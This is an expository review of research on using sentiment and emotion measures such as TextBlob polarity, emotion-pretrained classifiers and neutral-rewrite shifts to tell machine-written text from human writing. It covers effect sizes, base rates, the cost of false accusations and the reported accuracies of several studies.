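A small difference can still help detect model-written text in a large collection. If half of a batch of 1,000 reviews came from a model and d was 0.5, the batch's average would be 0.25 standard deviations above the human average. Chance alone moves an average of 1,000 texts by only about 0.03 standard deviations, so the increase would be obvious. A review site that knew the human average could then suspect that models wrote many of its reviews, but it couldn't tell which ones.

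#### When only the spread differs

A narrower spread of scores could also suggest machine authorship, although the evidence that machine text varies less in emotion is weak. Suppose human and machine texts have the same average polarity, but the standard deviation of human scores is twice as large. Scores near the average are then more common among machine texts, while human texts have more extreme scores. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the changeover comes at √(8 ln 2 ÷ 3), or about 1.36, machine standard deviations on either side of the average.

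Labeling every text that scores between those points as machine-written catches 83% of the machine texts and wrongly flags 50% of the human ones, for an accuracy of about 66%. That equals the accuracy for a d of 0.8, even though the averages here are identical. The AUC for polarity would be 0.5, because a machine text is as likely to score lower than a human text as higher, so a study that reported only AUC would miss this difference. The rule would also be unfair to people who write calmly, because it flags texts for having a moderate tone.

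### Why most flagged texts can be human

These accuracies assume that half the texts are machine-written. Suppose instead that a teacher has 1,000 essays and a model wrote 100 of them. A rule that catches 60% of machine texts and wrongly flags 40% of human ones, roughly what the halfway cutoff achieves when d is 0.5, would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 machine texts | 60 | 40 |
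| 900 human texts | 360 | 540 |

Only 60 of the 420 flagged essays, or about 14%, are machine-written. The teacher already knew that any essay had a 10% chance of being machine-written, so a flag adds very little. Accuracy is also misleading. The rule classifies 600 of the 1,000 essays correctly, but a teacher who assumed that students wrote all of them would classify 900 correctly.

A higher cutoff reduces the number of wrong accusations but misses nearly all the machine essays. If the teacher sets the cutoff at a score that only 1% of human essays exceed, the rule catches about 3 of the 100 machine essays and flags 9 human ones.

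Even a very positive sentiment score is weak evidence that a machine wrote the text. With a d of 0.5, a score two standard deviations above the human average is higher than about 98% of human scores, but it is only 2.4 times as common among machine texts as among human texts. If 10% of all texts are machine-written, a text with that score has a 21% chance of being machine-written.

### What TextBlob's scores achieved in tests

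In *Classification of Human- and AI-Generated Texts*, Mindner, Schlippe and Schaaff (2023) tested how well polarity and subjectivity identify ChatGPT's writing. They took excerpts from English Wikipedia articles on 100 topics in school subjects such as biology, music and history. They had ChatGPT write a new text on each topic and rephrase each excerpt, then repeated both tasks with an added instruction to write "in a way a human would do it".

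They trained three kinds of classifier on 37 features, including TextBlob's two scores. The table shows how accurately the classifiers separated ChatGPT's texts from the Wikipedia excerpts, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each range covers the results of the three classifiers, and the last column gives the best result from the systems that combined all the feature categories.

| ChatGPT's task | Polarity | Polarity and subjectivity | All categories, best result |
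|---|---|---|---|
| Write a text | 62–66% | 72–75% | 98% |
| Write a text as a human would | 68–72% | 73–76% | 95% |
| Rephrase an excerpt | 59–66% | 52–66% | 79% |
| Rephrase an excerpt as a human would | 58–64% | 55–63% | 82% |

On the newly written texts, polarity alone identified the author about as accurately as a d of 0.6 to 0.8 would allow. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT was more positive, because the classifiers can also learn that scores within a certain range suggest a machine. A narrower spread in ChatGPT's scores could have produced the same accuracy, as in the example above. The paper plots the distribution of subjectivity but not of polarity, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

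The corpus is also small. Each test used 200 texts, and the researchers held out 20 of them in each of five rounds and averaged the results, so each accuracy is based on about 100 predictions. An accuracy of 66% therefore has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and most of the differences between the polarity rows could be due to chance.

Using subjectivity scores raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points on the texts ChatGPT wrote from a plain request. More of those texts than of the Wikipedia excerpts had high subjectivity scores, which Mindner and colleagues attribute to ChatGPT's preference tuning. A difference in register is at least as plausible an explanation. Wikipedia's article on Vienna begins by calling it "the capital, largest city, and one of nine states of Austria". ChatGPT, asked only for a text about Vienna, called it "a city rich in history, culture, and entertainment".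 A person given the same vague request might also write something closer to a travel brochure than an encyclopedia.

The results for rephrased text support this explanation. When ChatGPT had to keep the content of an encyclopedia entry, adding subjectivity did not consistently help, and one classifier fell to 52%. People often use models to revise their own writing, so rephrasing may be the more realistic test.

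GPTZero, a commercial detector, correctly classified 76% of the newly written texts, and the classifiers using TextBlob's two scores nearly matched it. But those classifiers were trained on other texts from the same corpus, which gave them an advantage over GPTZero.

#### The same test in four languages

Schaaff, Schlippe and Mindner (2023) extended the test to three more languages in *Classification of Human- and AI-Generated Texts for English, French, German, and Spanish*. They used versions of TextBlob for French and German and translated the Spanish texts into English before scoring them.

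| Language | Polarity and subjectivity, new texts | Polarity and subjectivity, rephrased texts | All features, new texts, best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72–75% | 52–66% | 98% |
| French | 61–67% | 51–57% | 95% |
| German | 63–64% | 54–62% | 97% |
| Spanish | 72–76% | 53–58% | 99% |

The sentiment features worked best in English and in Spanish translated into English, so the difference may come from the tools rather than from how ChatGPT writes in each language. Schaaff and colleagues describe the German texts as the most objective, whether people or ChatGPT wrote them. But the German version of TextBlob has no subjectivity values in its lexicon, so this result probably reflects a flaw in the measurement. The German classifiers would then have relied only on polarity, and their 63 to 64% on new texts is close to what polarity alone achieved in English.

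### What sentiment adds to other features

A weak clue can still help when combined with others. If several features are independent, their effect sizes combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Twenty features with a d of 0.5 each would act together like a single feature with a d of √(20 × 0.25), or 2.2, and the best accuracy would rise from 60% to 87%. Markowitz and colleagues also used several features to get the 66 to 86% accuracy they reported, so that result doesn't show how well emotional language identifies the author by itself.

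By the same formula, adding one weak feature to a strong set raises accuracy only slightly. A set with a combined d of 2 has an accuracy of 84.1%, and adding an independent feature with a d of 0.5 raises it to 84.9%. The gain is usually smaller because features overlap. For instance, a count of adjectives already captures some of what TextBlob measures.

Mindner and colleagues did not test their full feature set without the sentiment scores, so their study can't show exactly what the scores added. But features such as counts of words, sentences and punctuation marks reached 97% on the newly written texts without sentiment, which left little room for improvement. They also compared full sets with and without their ten new features, including subjectivity. Adding the ten raised the best classifier from 97% to 98% but lowered each of the other two by 2 points.

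Santos and Antonio (2025), in *Improving trust in online reviews*, ran a similar comparison on 1,594 hotel reviews. Their basic detectors used word frequencies, giving more weight to words that were rare in the collection. Adding 14 features, including polarity and subjectivity, raised the accuracy of the three best detectors of this kind by 1.9 to 3.1 points. The rest of the added features measured things like readability, contractions and adjectives, so sentiment can account for only part of this modest gain.

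The broadest evidence comes from El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*. They trained classifiers on 284 features, 36 of which measured emotion, using text from 30 models in 10 domains such as news, stories and Yelp reviews. When they removed one group of features at a time, only removing lexical richness (how varied a text's vocabulary is) consistently reduced accuracy on model families that the classifier hadn't seen in training. The effect of removing the other groups, including emotion, depended on the models and the kind of text.

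This suggests that a detector with many other features usually doesn't need emotion features. The emotion features may still have carried information, but the set also included 77 psycholinguistic features, some of which may overlap with them and could have replaced them.

Grammar appears to be a stronger clue to authorship than sentiment. Nieth and colleagues trained a simple classifier on grammatical features and got an AUC above 0.9 in every register they tested. A single normally distributed score would need a d of at least 1.8 to do as well.

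### Whether sentiment explains why detectors fail

The antenna reviews described earlier come from an experiment by Xia and colleagues on why a detector that works on one kind of machine text often fails on another. They collected 12,000 human texts from four domains: scientific abstracts, product reviews, news, and answers to questions. Seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, wrote a counterpart to each human text for each of six prompts, 504,000 machine texts in all.

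The researchers trained a separate detector for each combination of model, prompt and domain, using two small language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Most detectors were nearly perfect on the combination they were trained on. The researchers then tested them with a different prompt, model or domain. Changing the domain reduced accuracy the most, to as low as 57% for detectors trained on abstracts and tested on news.

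To look for an explanation, Xia and colleagues measured 80 linguistic features, including TextBlob's polarity and subjectivity. For each feature, they calculated the difference between human and machine texts in the training data, then subtracted the same difference in the test data to get the shift. For example, if human reviews have an average polarity of 0.20 in both sets, and machine reviews average 0.35 in the training data and 0.22 in the test data, the differences are −0.15 and −0.02, and the shift is −0.13.

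They then calculated how strongly these shifts correlated with the detectors' accuracy, ignoring the sign. For polarity, the correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.26, depending on the detector and on whether the prompt, model or domain had changed. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation in accuracy. For subjectivity, the highest correlation was 0.13, which accounts for less than 2%. The strongest correlation for any feature was 0.42, for past-tense verbs.

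These numbers measure how well trained detectors transfer to new conditions, not how well polarity classifies texts. The detectors took the words as input and never received a polarity score. If every machine text, under every prompt and in every domain, scored exactly 0.3 higher in polarity than its human counterpart, and human scores hardly varied, polarity would identify the author almost perfectly. But the shift would always be zero, so it couldn't explain any change in accuracy.

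Correlating accuracy with the shift in polarity could also miss some of polarity's influence on transfer. The paper gives each shift a sign, so training on A and testing on B gives the opposite shift from training on B and testing on A. Suppose accuracy is 99% with no shift and 70% with a shift of either +0.1 or −0.1. Larger shifts go with lower accuracy, but the correlation is zero because the two directions cancel out. Correlating accuracy with the size of the shift, ignoring its sign, would test the idea more directly.

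### How genre, topic and prompt move the score

A cutoff that works for one kind of text can fail on another. In the four collections of answers that Ha and O'Donoghue scored with TextBlob, average human polarity ranged from 0.05 for computing topics to 0.14 for medicine. The gap between people and ChatGPT within a collection was never more than 0.04. A cutoff halfway between the human and ChatGPT averages for computing would be 0.06 and would label the average human answer about medicine as machine-written.

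Human text can also be more positive than machine text. In *Decoding AI and Human Authorship*, Akinwande, Adeliyi and Yussuph (2024) analysed 100,000 essays from a public collection and found that the human-written essays were slightly more positive than the machine-written ones. The most common polarity score was around 0.1 in both groups. A rule that labelled positive essays as machine-written would probably do slightly worse than guessing on this collection.

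Akinwande and colleagues' classifier, which correctly labeled 91% of the essays, made some use of sentiment. Sentiment had an importance score of 0.12, compared with 0.47 for average word length, out of a total of 1 for all features. The score measures how much the classifier relied on a feature during training, not how many correct answers it would lose without that feature. A second classifier, based on BERT, was right 63% of the time. Labeling every essay as human would have done equally well, because people wrote 63% of them.

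Findings on subjectivity also conflict. ChatGPT's texts were more subjective than Wikipedia's, but Freijedo Aduna, Yaiche and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE (Subjectivity-Aware Generation Estimator)*, found the reverse in peer reviews of machine learning papers. They criticise TextBlob's lexicon for relying mostly on adjectives and so missing the subjectivity in words such as "might" and "should". Their own model rates each sentence from 1 to 5. The register and the tool both differ from those in the Wikipedia study, so either could explain the reversal.

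Freijedo Aduna and colleagues also measured how much subjectivity varied from sentence to sentence. The typical standard deviation was 0.52 in human reviews and 0.40 in machine ones. The effect size, a Cliff's delta of 0.496, is equivalent to an AUC of 0.75, which means a randomly chosen human review varies more than a randomly chosen machine review about three times out of four. This is a better clue than most of the differences in average sentiment, but it has the same weakness for a single text, and subjectivity isn't the same as emotion.

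#### Tone on request

A user can ask for a particular tone. Santos and Antonio wanted varied data, so they had ChatGPT, Gemini and two other tools produce equal numbers of positive and negative hotel reviews. This choice largely determined the average sentiment of the generated reviews. In their data, the generated reviews were closer to neutral than the genuine ones, but the researchers didn't test whether the difference was statistically significant. A hotel owner posting generated reviews on a real site would probably ask for praise for their own hotel and complaints about a rival.

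Asking a model to sound human may not hide its tone. In the Wikipedia study, polarity alone identified the author at least as well when ChatGPT had that instruction. ChatGPT then wrote about Vienna, if anything, more enthusiastically, calling the city "beautiful and historic". An instruction to write plainly and mention some drawbacks would probably lower the polarity score more.

Example texts in the prompt can also change the result. In the experiment by Xia and colleagues, the complaint about tangled antenna cables came from a prompt with one human review and no star rating. A prompt with three human reviews and no rating produced a list of advantages followed by "Cons: None that I can think of!" Across the whole experiment, the detectors' accuracy fell the most, to between 80% and 89%, when they were transferred to or from the prompt with three human reviews.

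Prompts can weaken other clues too. In *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* (2024), people judging who had written a text had an AUC of 0.83 when the model had simple instructions and 0.62 when its instructions were designed to mislead them. If their judgements had followed normal curves, this drop would correspond to d falling from about 1.3 to 0.4.

### What a wrong accusation costs

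A detector that wrongly flags a human-written review may harm its author, whereas missing a machine-written one leaves another unreliable review on a website. Freijedo Aduna and colleagues warn that false accusations over peer reviews can damage researchers' reputations and careers. For hotel reviews, Santos and Antonio worry about honest guests who used AI only to correct their grammar. Removing their reviews could discourage them from writing more.

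Even a detector far better than a sentiment score can wrongly accuse many reviewers. Santos and Antonio's final detector was 94.7% accurate. Its reported results imply that it caught 139 of 149 generated reviews and wrongly flagged 7 of 170 genuine ones. If only 10% of the reviews on a site were generated, the detector would catch about 93 generated reviews in every 1,000 reviews and wrongly flag about 37 genuine ones, so more than a quarter of the flagged reviews would be genuine.

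A system with a high AUC can have the same problem. The system by Freijedo Aduna and colleagues, which combines subjectivity with whether each sentence is an assertion, a question or something else, has an AUC of 0.957. When they limited false alarms to 1% of human reviews, it caught only 46.8% of machine reviews. If 10% of all reviews were machine-written, about 84% of its flags would be correct. The system was more useful when added to another detector, Sem-Detect, which compares a review with ones that models write about the same paper. At the same false-alarm rate, Sem-Detect caught 87.4% of machine reviews alone and 98.5% with the system added.

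The certainty needed to accuse someone depends on how much worse a wrong accusation is than a missed machine text. If it is nine times as bad, an accusation makes sense only when the chance that a machine wrote the text is above 90%. Suppose 10% of texts are machine-written, d is 0.5, and human texts have an average polarity of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.15. To reach 90% certainty, the score would have to be about nine standard deviations above the human average. That is a polarity of about 1.46, which is above TextBlob's maximum of 1.

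## Detectors and readers that use emotion in other ways

A single polarity score discards most of what a text expresses. Other methods use more of it. For example, one trains a detector to recognise emotions before training it to recognise machine text, and another measures how much a text's sentiment changes when a model rewrites it neutrally. Human readers also use tone to judge whether a machine wrote a text, although they disagree about what it means.

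### Training a detector on emotion first

*How Emotions Can Help Detect Synthetic Text* (Cowap, 2025) tests whether training a detector on emotion makes it more accurate. Cowap first presented the method, emoBERTsynth, in 2023. Cowap reasons that emotion doesn't drive a model's writing as it does a person's, so the emotions in machine text may fit together badly. In one generated news item, a television star has "two recent heartbreaks" and a "rocky relationship" with her child, and the drama leaves her "engaged in peace and happiness". The emotion-trained detector identified the item as machine-written, but a detector without that training did not.

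Cowap built the detector in three steps:

1. The small language model BERT learned to label 5,000 news headlines with one of six emotions.
2. Cowap replaced the model's final layer, which had an output for each emotion, with one that had two outputs, human and machine.
3. The model learned to separate human news articles from articles by Grover, a news-writing model from 2019.

The finished detector reads up to about 384 words and outputs only an authorship label. Its emotion training was not very successful. After the first step, the model correctly labelled 39% of the headlines held back for checking, while always answering "surprise", the most common label, would have scored about 30%.

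The comparison detector skipped the first step. The table gives the accuracy of both versions, including one built on BLOOM, a larger language model.

| Detector | Machine text | Without emotion training | With emotion training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | News by a small Grover | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| BERT | News by a large Grover | 74.8% | 76.2% |
| BLOOM | News by a small Grover | 83.4% | 86.8% |
| BERT | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) on five subjects | 67% | 76% |

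In the first test, emotion training helped in all five runs. The averages imply that the share of human articles wrongly flagged fell from about 22% to 17%, while the share of machine articles missed rose from 8% to 11%.

The ChatGPT test used only 50 human and 50 generated texts. Both detectors identified all 50 generated texts, so the whole gain came from wrongly flagging 24 human texts instead of 33. The better detector still flagged nearly half of the human texts, which makes it of little use.

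#### Whether emotion explains the gain

Any extra training might improve a detector, so Cowap repeated the first step with the same headlines but randomly shuffled the emotion labels. In this set of tests, accuracy was 84.8% without the first step, 85.4% with shuffled labels and 86.5% with correct labels. About a third of the gain therefore came from training that contained no information about emotion.

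The remaining 1.1 points could be due to chance. Cowap gives no variance for these tests, and the plain detector's accuracy ranged from 83.2% to 86.7% over its five runs.

Training BERT first on polarity, by having it sort about 68,000 film reviews into positive and negative, helped even less. The final accuracy was 85.0%, slightly below the result for random labels. The benefit may have been smaller because film reviews differ from news, but the test provides no evidence that a detector gains much from learning polarity.

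### Rewriting a text in a neutral tone

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *DSIPA*, propose a detector that compares a text with versions rewritten to be neutral. They expect human text to change more than machine text because it contains more emotion for the rewriting to remove.

The input is a single text. GPT-4 rewrites it five times, following instructions such as "Rewrite this objectively and without emotion". A sentiment classifier then gives the original and each rewrite three probabilities, for negative, neutral and positive, which add up to 1. For each rewrite, the program calculates

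shift = |ln(n₁ ÷ n₂)| + |ln(u₁ ÷ u₂)| + |ln(p₁ ÷ p₂)|

where n, u and p are the negative, neutral and positive probabilities, 1 marks the original and 2 marks the rewrite. It averages the five shifts and labels the text machine-written if the average is below a threshold. The examples below are invented.

| Text | Original (negative, neutral, positive) | Neutral rewrite | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
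| Human complaint | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 2.51 |
| Generated review | 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.10, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.47 |

A second version changes the text after the neutral rewriting and then reverses the change, for example by putting the text into the third person and then back into the first. It then compares the sentiment of the result with that of the original.

Li and colleagues call the method "training-free" because it doesn't train a new classifier, but they still needed a validation set to choose the threshold. Their claim that the method doesn't depend on how much emotion a text expresses seems doubtful, since a calm report by a person has little emotion to remove, so it could shift as little as a machine text. The logarithms are also a problem because they magnify changes in tiny probabilities. A rise from 0.01 to 0.03 adds as much to the shift as a rise from 0.3 to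 0.9, although a reader might not notice the first.

#### Results and comparison with other detectors

The tests covered Reuters news, student essays, Yelp reviews, academic abstracts and solutions to programming problems. The generators included GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and GPT-5.2. The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, for two of the collections.

| Detector | What it measures | News | Reviews |
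|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | Features chosen by its developers | 81.2 | 83.2 |
| RAIDAR | How much a text changes when a model rewrites it | 86.1 | 87.1 |
| R-Detect | Differences between a text and several rewrites | 87.2 | 88.2 |
| Binoculars | How predictable two language models find a text | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| DSIPA, first version | Shift in sentiment after neutral rewriting | 88.5 | 89.3 |
| DSIPA, second version | Shift in sentiment after further changes | 89.2 | 89.8 |

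DSIPA beats Binoculars by less than one point in both collections. The improvement of up to 49.89% reported in the abstract must come from a much weaker competitor or a harder test. Elsewhere the paper reports leads of 5 to 7 points on news and reviews and at least 10 points on code and academic papers.

RAIDAR is the most informative comparison because it also rewrites the text but doesn't measure sentiment. DSIPA scores 2 to 3 points higher in this table. Sentiment could explain at most that difference, and the two methods differ in other ways too. Li and colleagues varied the number of rewrites but did not test their procedure with a measure other than sentiment, such as the number of words changed. Rewriting tends to pull text towards a model's preferred tone, so machine text may shift less because it starts closer to that tone.

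The results on code also suggest that DSIPA detects something besides emotion. Its F1 was above 80% on programs by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though programs express hardly any feeling. Li and colleagues suggest that comments and variable names carry indirect signs of sentiment. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 makes fewer changes to machine-written code.

DSIPA works less well on short texts. On news by GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, its score rose from 78.5% for 64 tokens to 88.9% for 256 and 92.1% for 1,024. A separate test on GPT-5.2 news cut to 200 tokens gave 93.2%, higher than any of these, and Li and colleagues don't explain why. They also expect problems with kinds of writing that leave little room for varied sentiment, and with future models that imitate human emotion better. Like other detectors, DSIPA loses accuracy when someone alters machine-generated text.

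### How emotion changes within a text

Both projects also measured how emotion varies within a text, and their results conflict. Li and colleagues scored the sentiment of each sentence and averaged the size of the changes from one sentence to the next. For example, scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 give changes of 0.3 and 0.4, which average 0.35. Human texts averaged about 0.31, and texts by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 0.15. They compared 100 human and 100 machine texts from each of the five collections.

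Cowap found a small difference in the opposite direction in news. Neighbouring parts of an article had the same emotion label 40% of the time in human articles, and slightly less often in Grover's. The difference was statistically significant, but the two distributions were very similar. Cowap found the same pattern with positive and negative labels instead of eight emotions.

The conflict may come from differences between the generators. Grover is a much older model that sometimes lost coherence, as in the item about the television star, while GPT-4 and Gemini are chat models that may keep a steadier tone. The measures also differ, since a change from mild to strong praise affects a sentiment score but not a positive or negative label. A steady tone isn't a reliable sign of machine authorship across generations of models.

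### What readers make of tone

The annotators in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* used tone along with many other clues. They were 19 language model researchers and practitioners judging text in their native languages. They identified the human text with an average accuracy of 87.6% over nearly 9,000 examples in nine languages. They usually saw a human and a machine text side by side, which is easier than judging one alone. If scores follow normal curves, as assumed earlier, 87.6% accuracy on pairs corresponds to roughly 79% on single texts.

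Three annotators distinguished generated Chinese school essays from students' essays with accuracies of 96 to 99%, and tone was one of the signs they noted. The generated essays were mostly neutral or positive, whereas the students also expressed sadness, anger and confusion. But the generated essays also tended to begin with a labelled title and use stock connecting words such as "first" and "finally", so the annotators might have done just as well without considering tone. On Arabic tweets, which offered few such clues, accuracy was only 50.1%.

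The annotators then wrote new prompts asking for concrete details, less formulaic structure and more varied sentiment. Their average accuracy on the new texts fell to 72.5%, and 19 of 26 automatic detectors also became less accurate. The prompts changed several things at once, so the drop doesn't show how much tone had helped the annotators or the detectors. Some of the new Arabic tweets still had an inappropriately optimistic tone.

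Ordinary readers did much worse in an earlier study. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people to judge whether dating, freelance and Airbnb profiles were written by AI. In the three main experiments, accuracy was between 50% and 52%. Neither a bonus for good performance nor feedback after each answer helped.

When asked to explain a judgement, people mentioned tone 24% of the time. They associated warm, genuine language with human authors and impersonal, monotonous language with AI. The expert annotators did almost the opposite, treating a positive tone as a sign of a machine. Both ideas may have been reasonable at the time, because the studies used different kinds of models. The profiles came from versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 trained on real profiles, which probably copied their warmth. The later study mostly used chat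 models, whose training can make them more positive.

Jakesch and colleagues also compared the features that made people suspect AI with those that indicated it. Nonsensical and repetitive text were useful clues, and a rule that used only these two was right 58.8% of the time. But people also suspected profiles with grammatical errors, long words or unusual word pairs, all of which were more common in human profiles. They took first-person language and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, though neither had a significant connection with authorship.

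Readers shared a wrong impression of what human writing sounds like, so these mistakes were predictable enough to exploit. When the researchers selected generated profiles that a program predicted people would trust, readers judged 65.7% of them to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

### Text written to express a chosen emotion

A detector that depends on a model's usual tone might fail when the user asks for a different tone. In *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, Alsadhan (2026) had six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, write tweets expressing each of ten emotions, including anger, disgust, joy and sarcasm. The models wrote 60,000 tweets between December 2024 and March 2025. The prompt prohibited using the emotion's name or its direct synonyms.

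Choosing the emotion did not make the tweets hard to detect. A BERT detector without separate emotion training had an F1 of 0.97, which fell to 0.92 when Alsadhan removed all punctuation. However, the human texts came from existing collections, so differences in subject may have made detection easier.

Emotion classifiers transferred badly between the two sources. The table shows their average F1 scores for the ten emotions.

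| Training texts | Tested on human texts | Tested on machine texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Machine | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Alsadhan concludes that models express emotion differently from people. The prompt probably exaggerates the difference, because it barred the models from writing phrases like "I'm furious", which people were free to use. A classifier that had learned to look for such words would struggle with tweets that avoided them.

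The same restriction affects LIWC's Tone scores. Human tweets expressing anger scored 1, the lowest possible, while GPT-4o's scored 93 and DeepSeek's 94. The models may have failed to sound angry, or they may have expressed anger through sarcastic praise, which LIWC scores as positive because it counts words. Tweets expressing disgust, however, scored 17 when written by people and 1 when written by Gemini or Mistral. These two models could evidently write very negative text when asked, as Llama 2 Chat did with book reviews.

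These tweets would be a hard test for DSIPA. If a generated complaint is angry, a neutral rewrite would remove a lot of emotion, so the sentiment could shift as much as it does for a human complaint.
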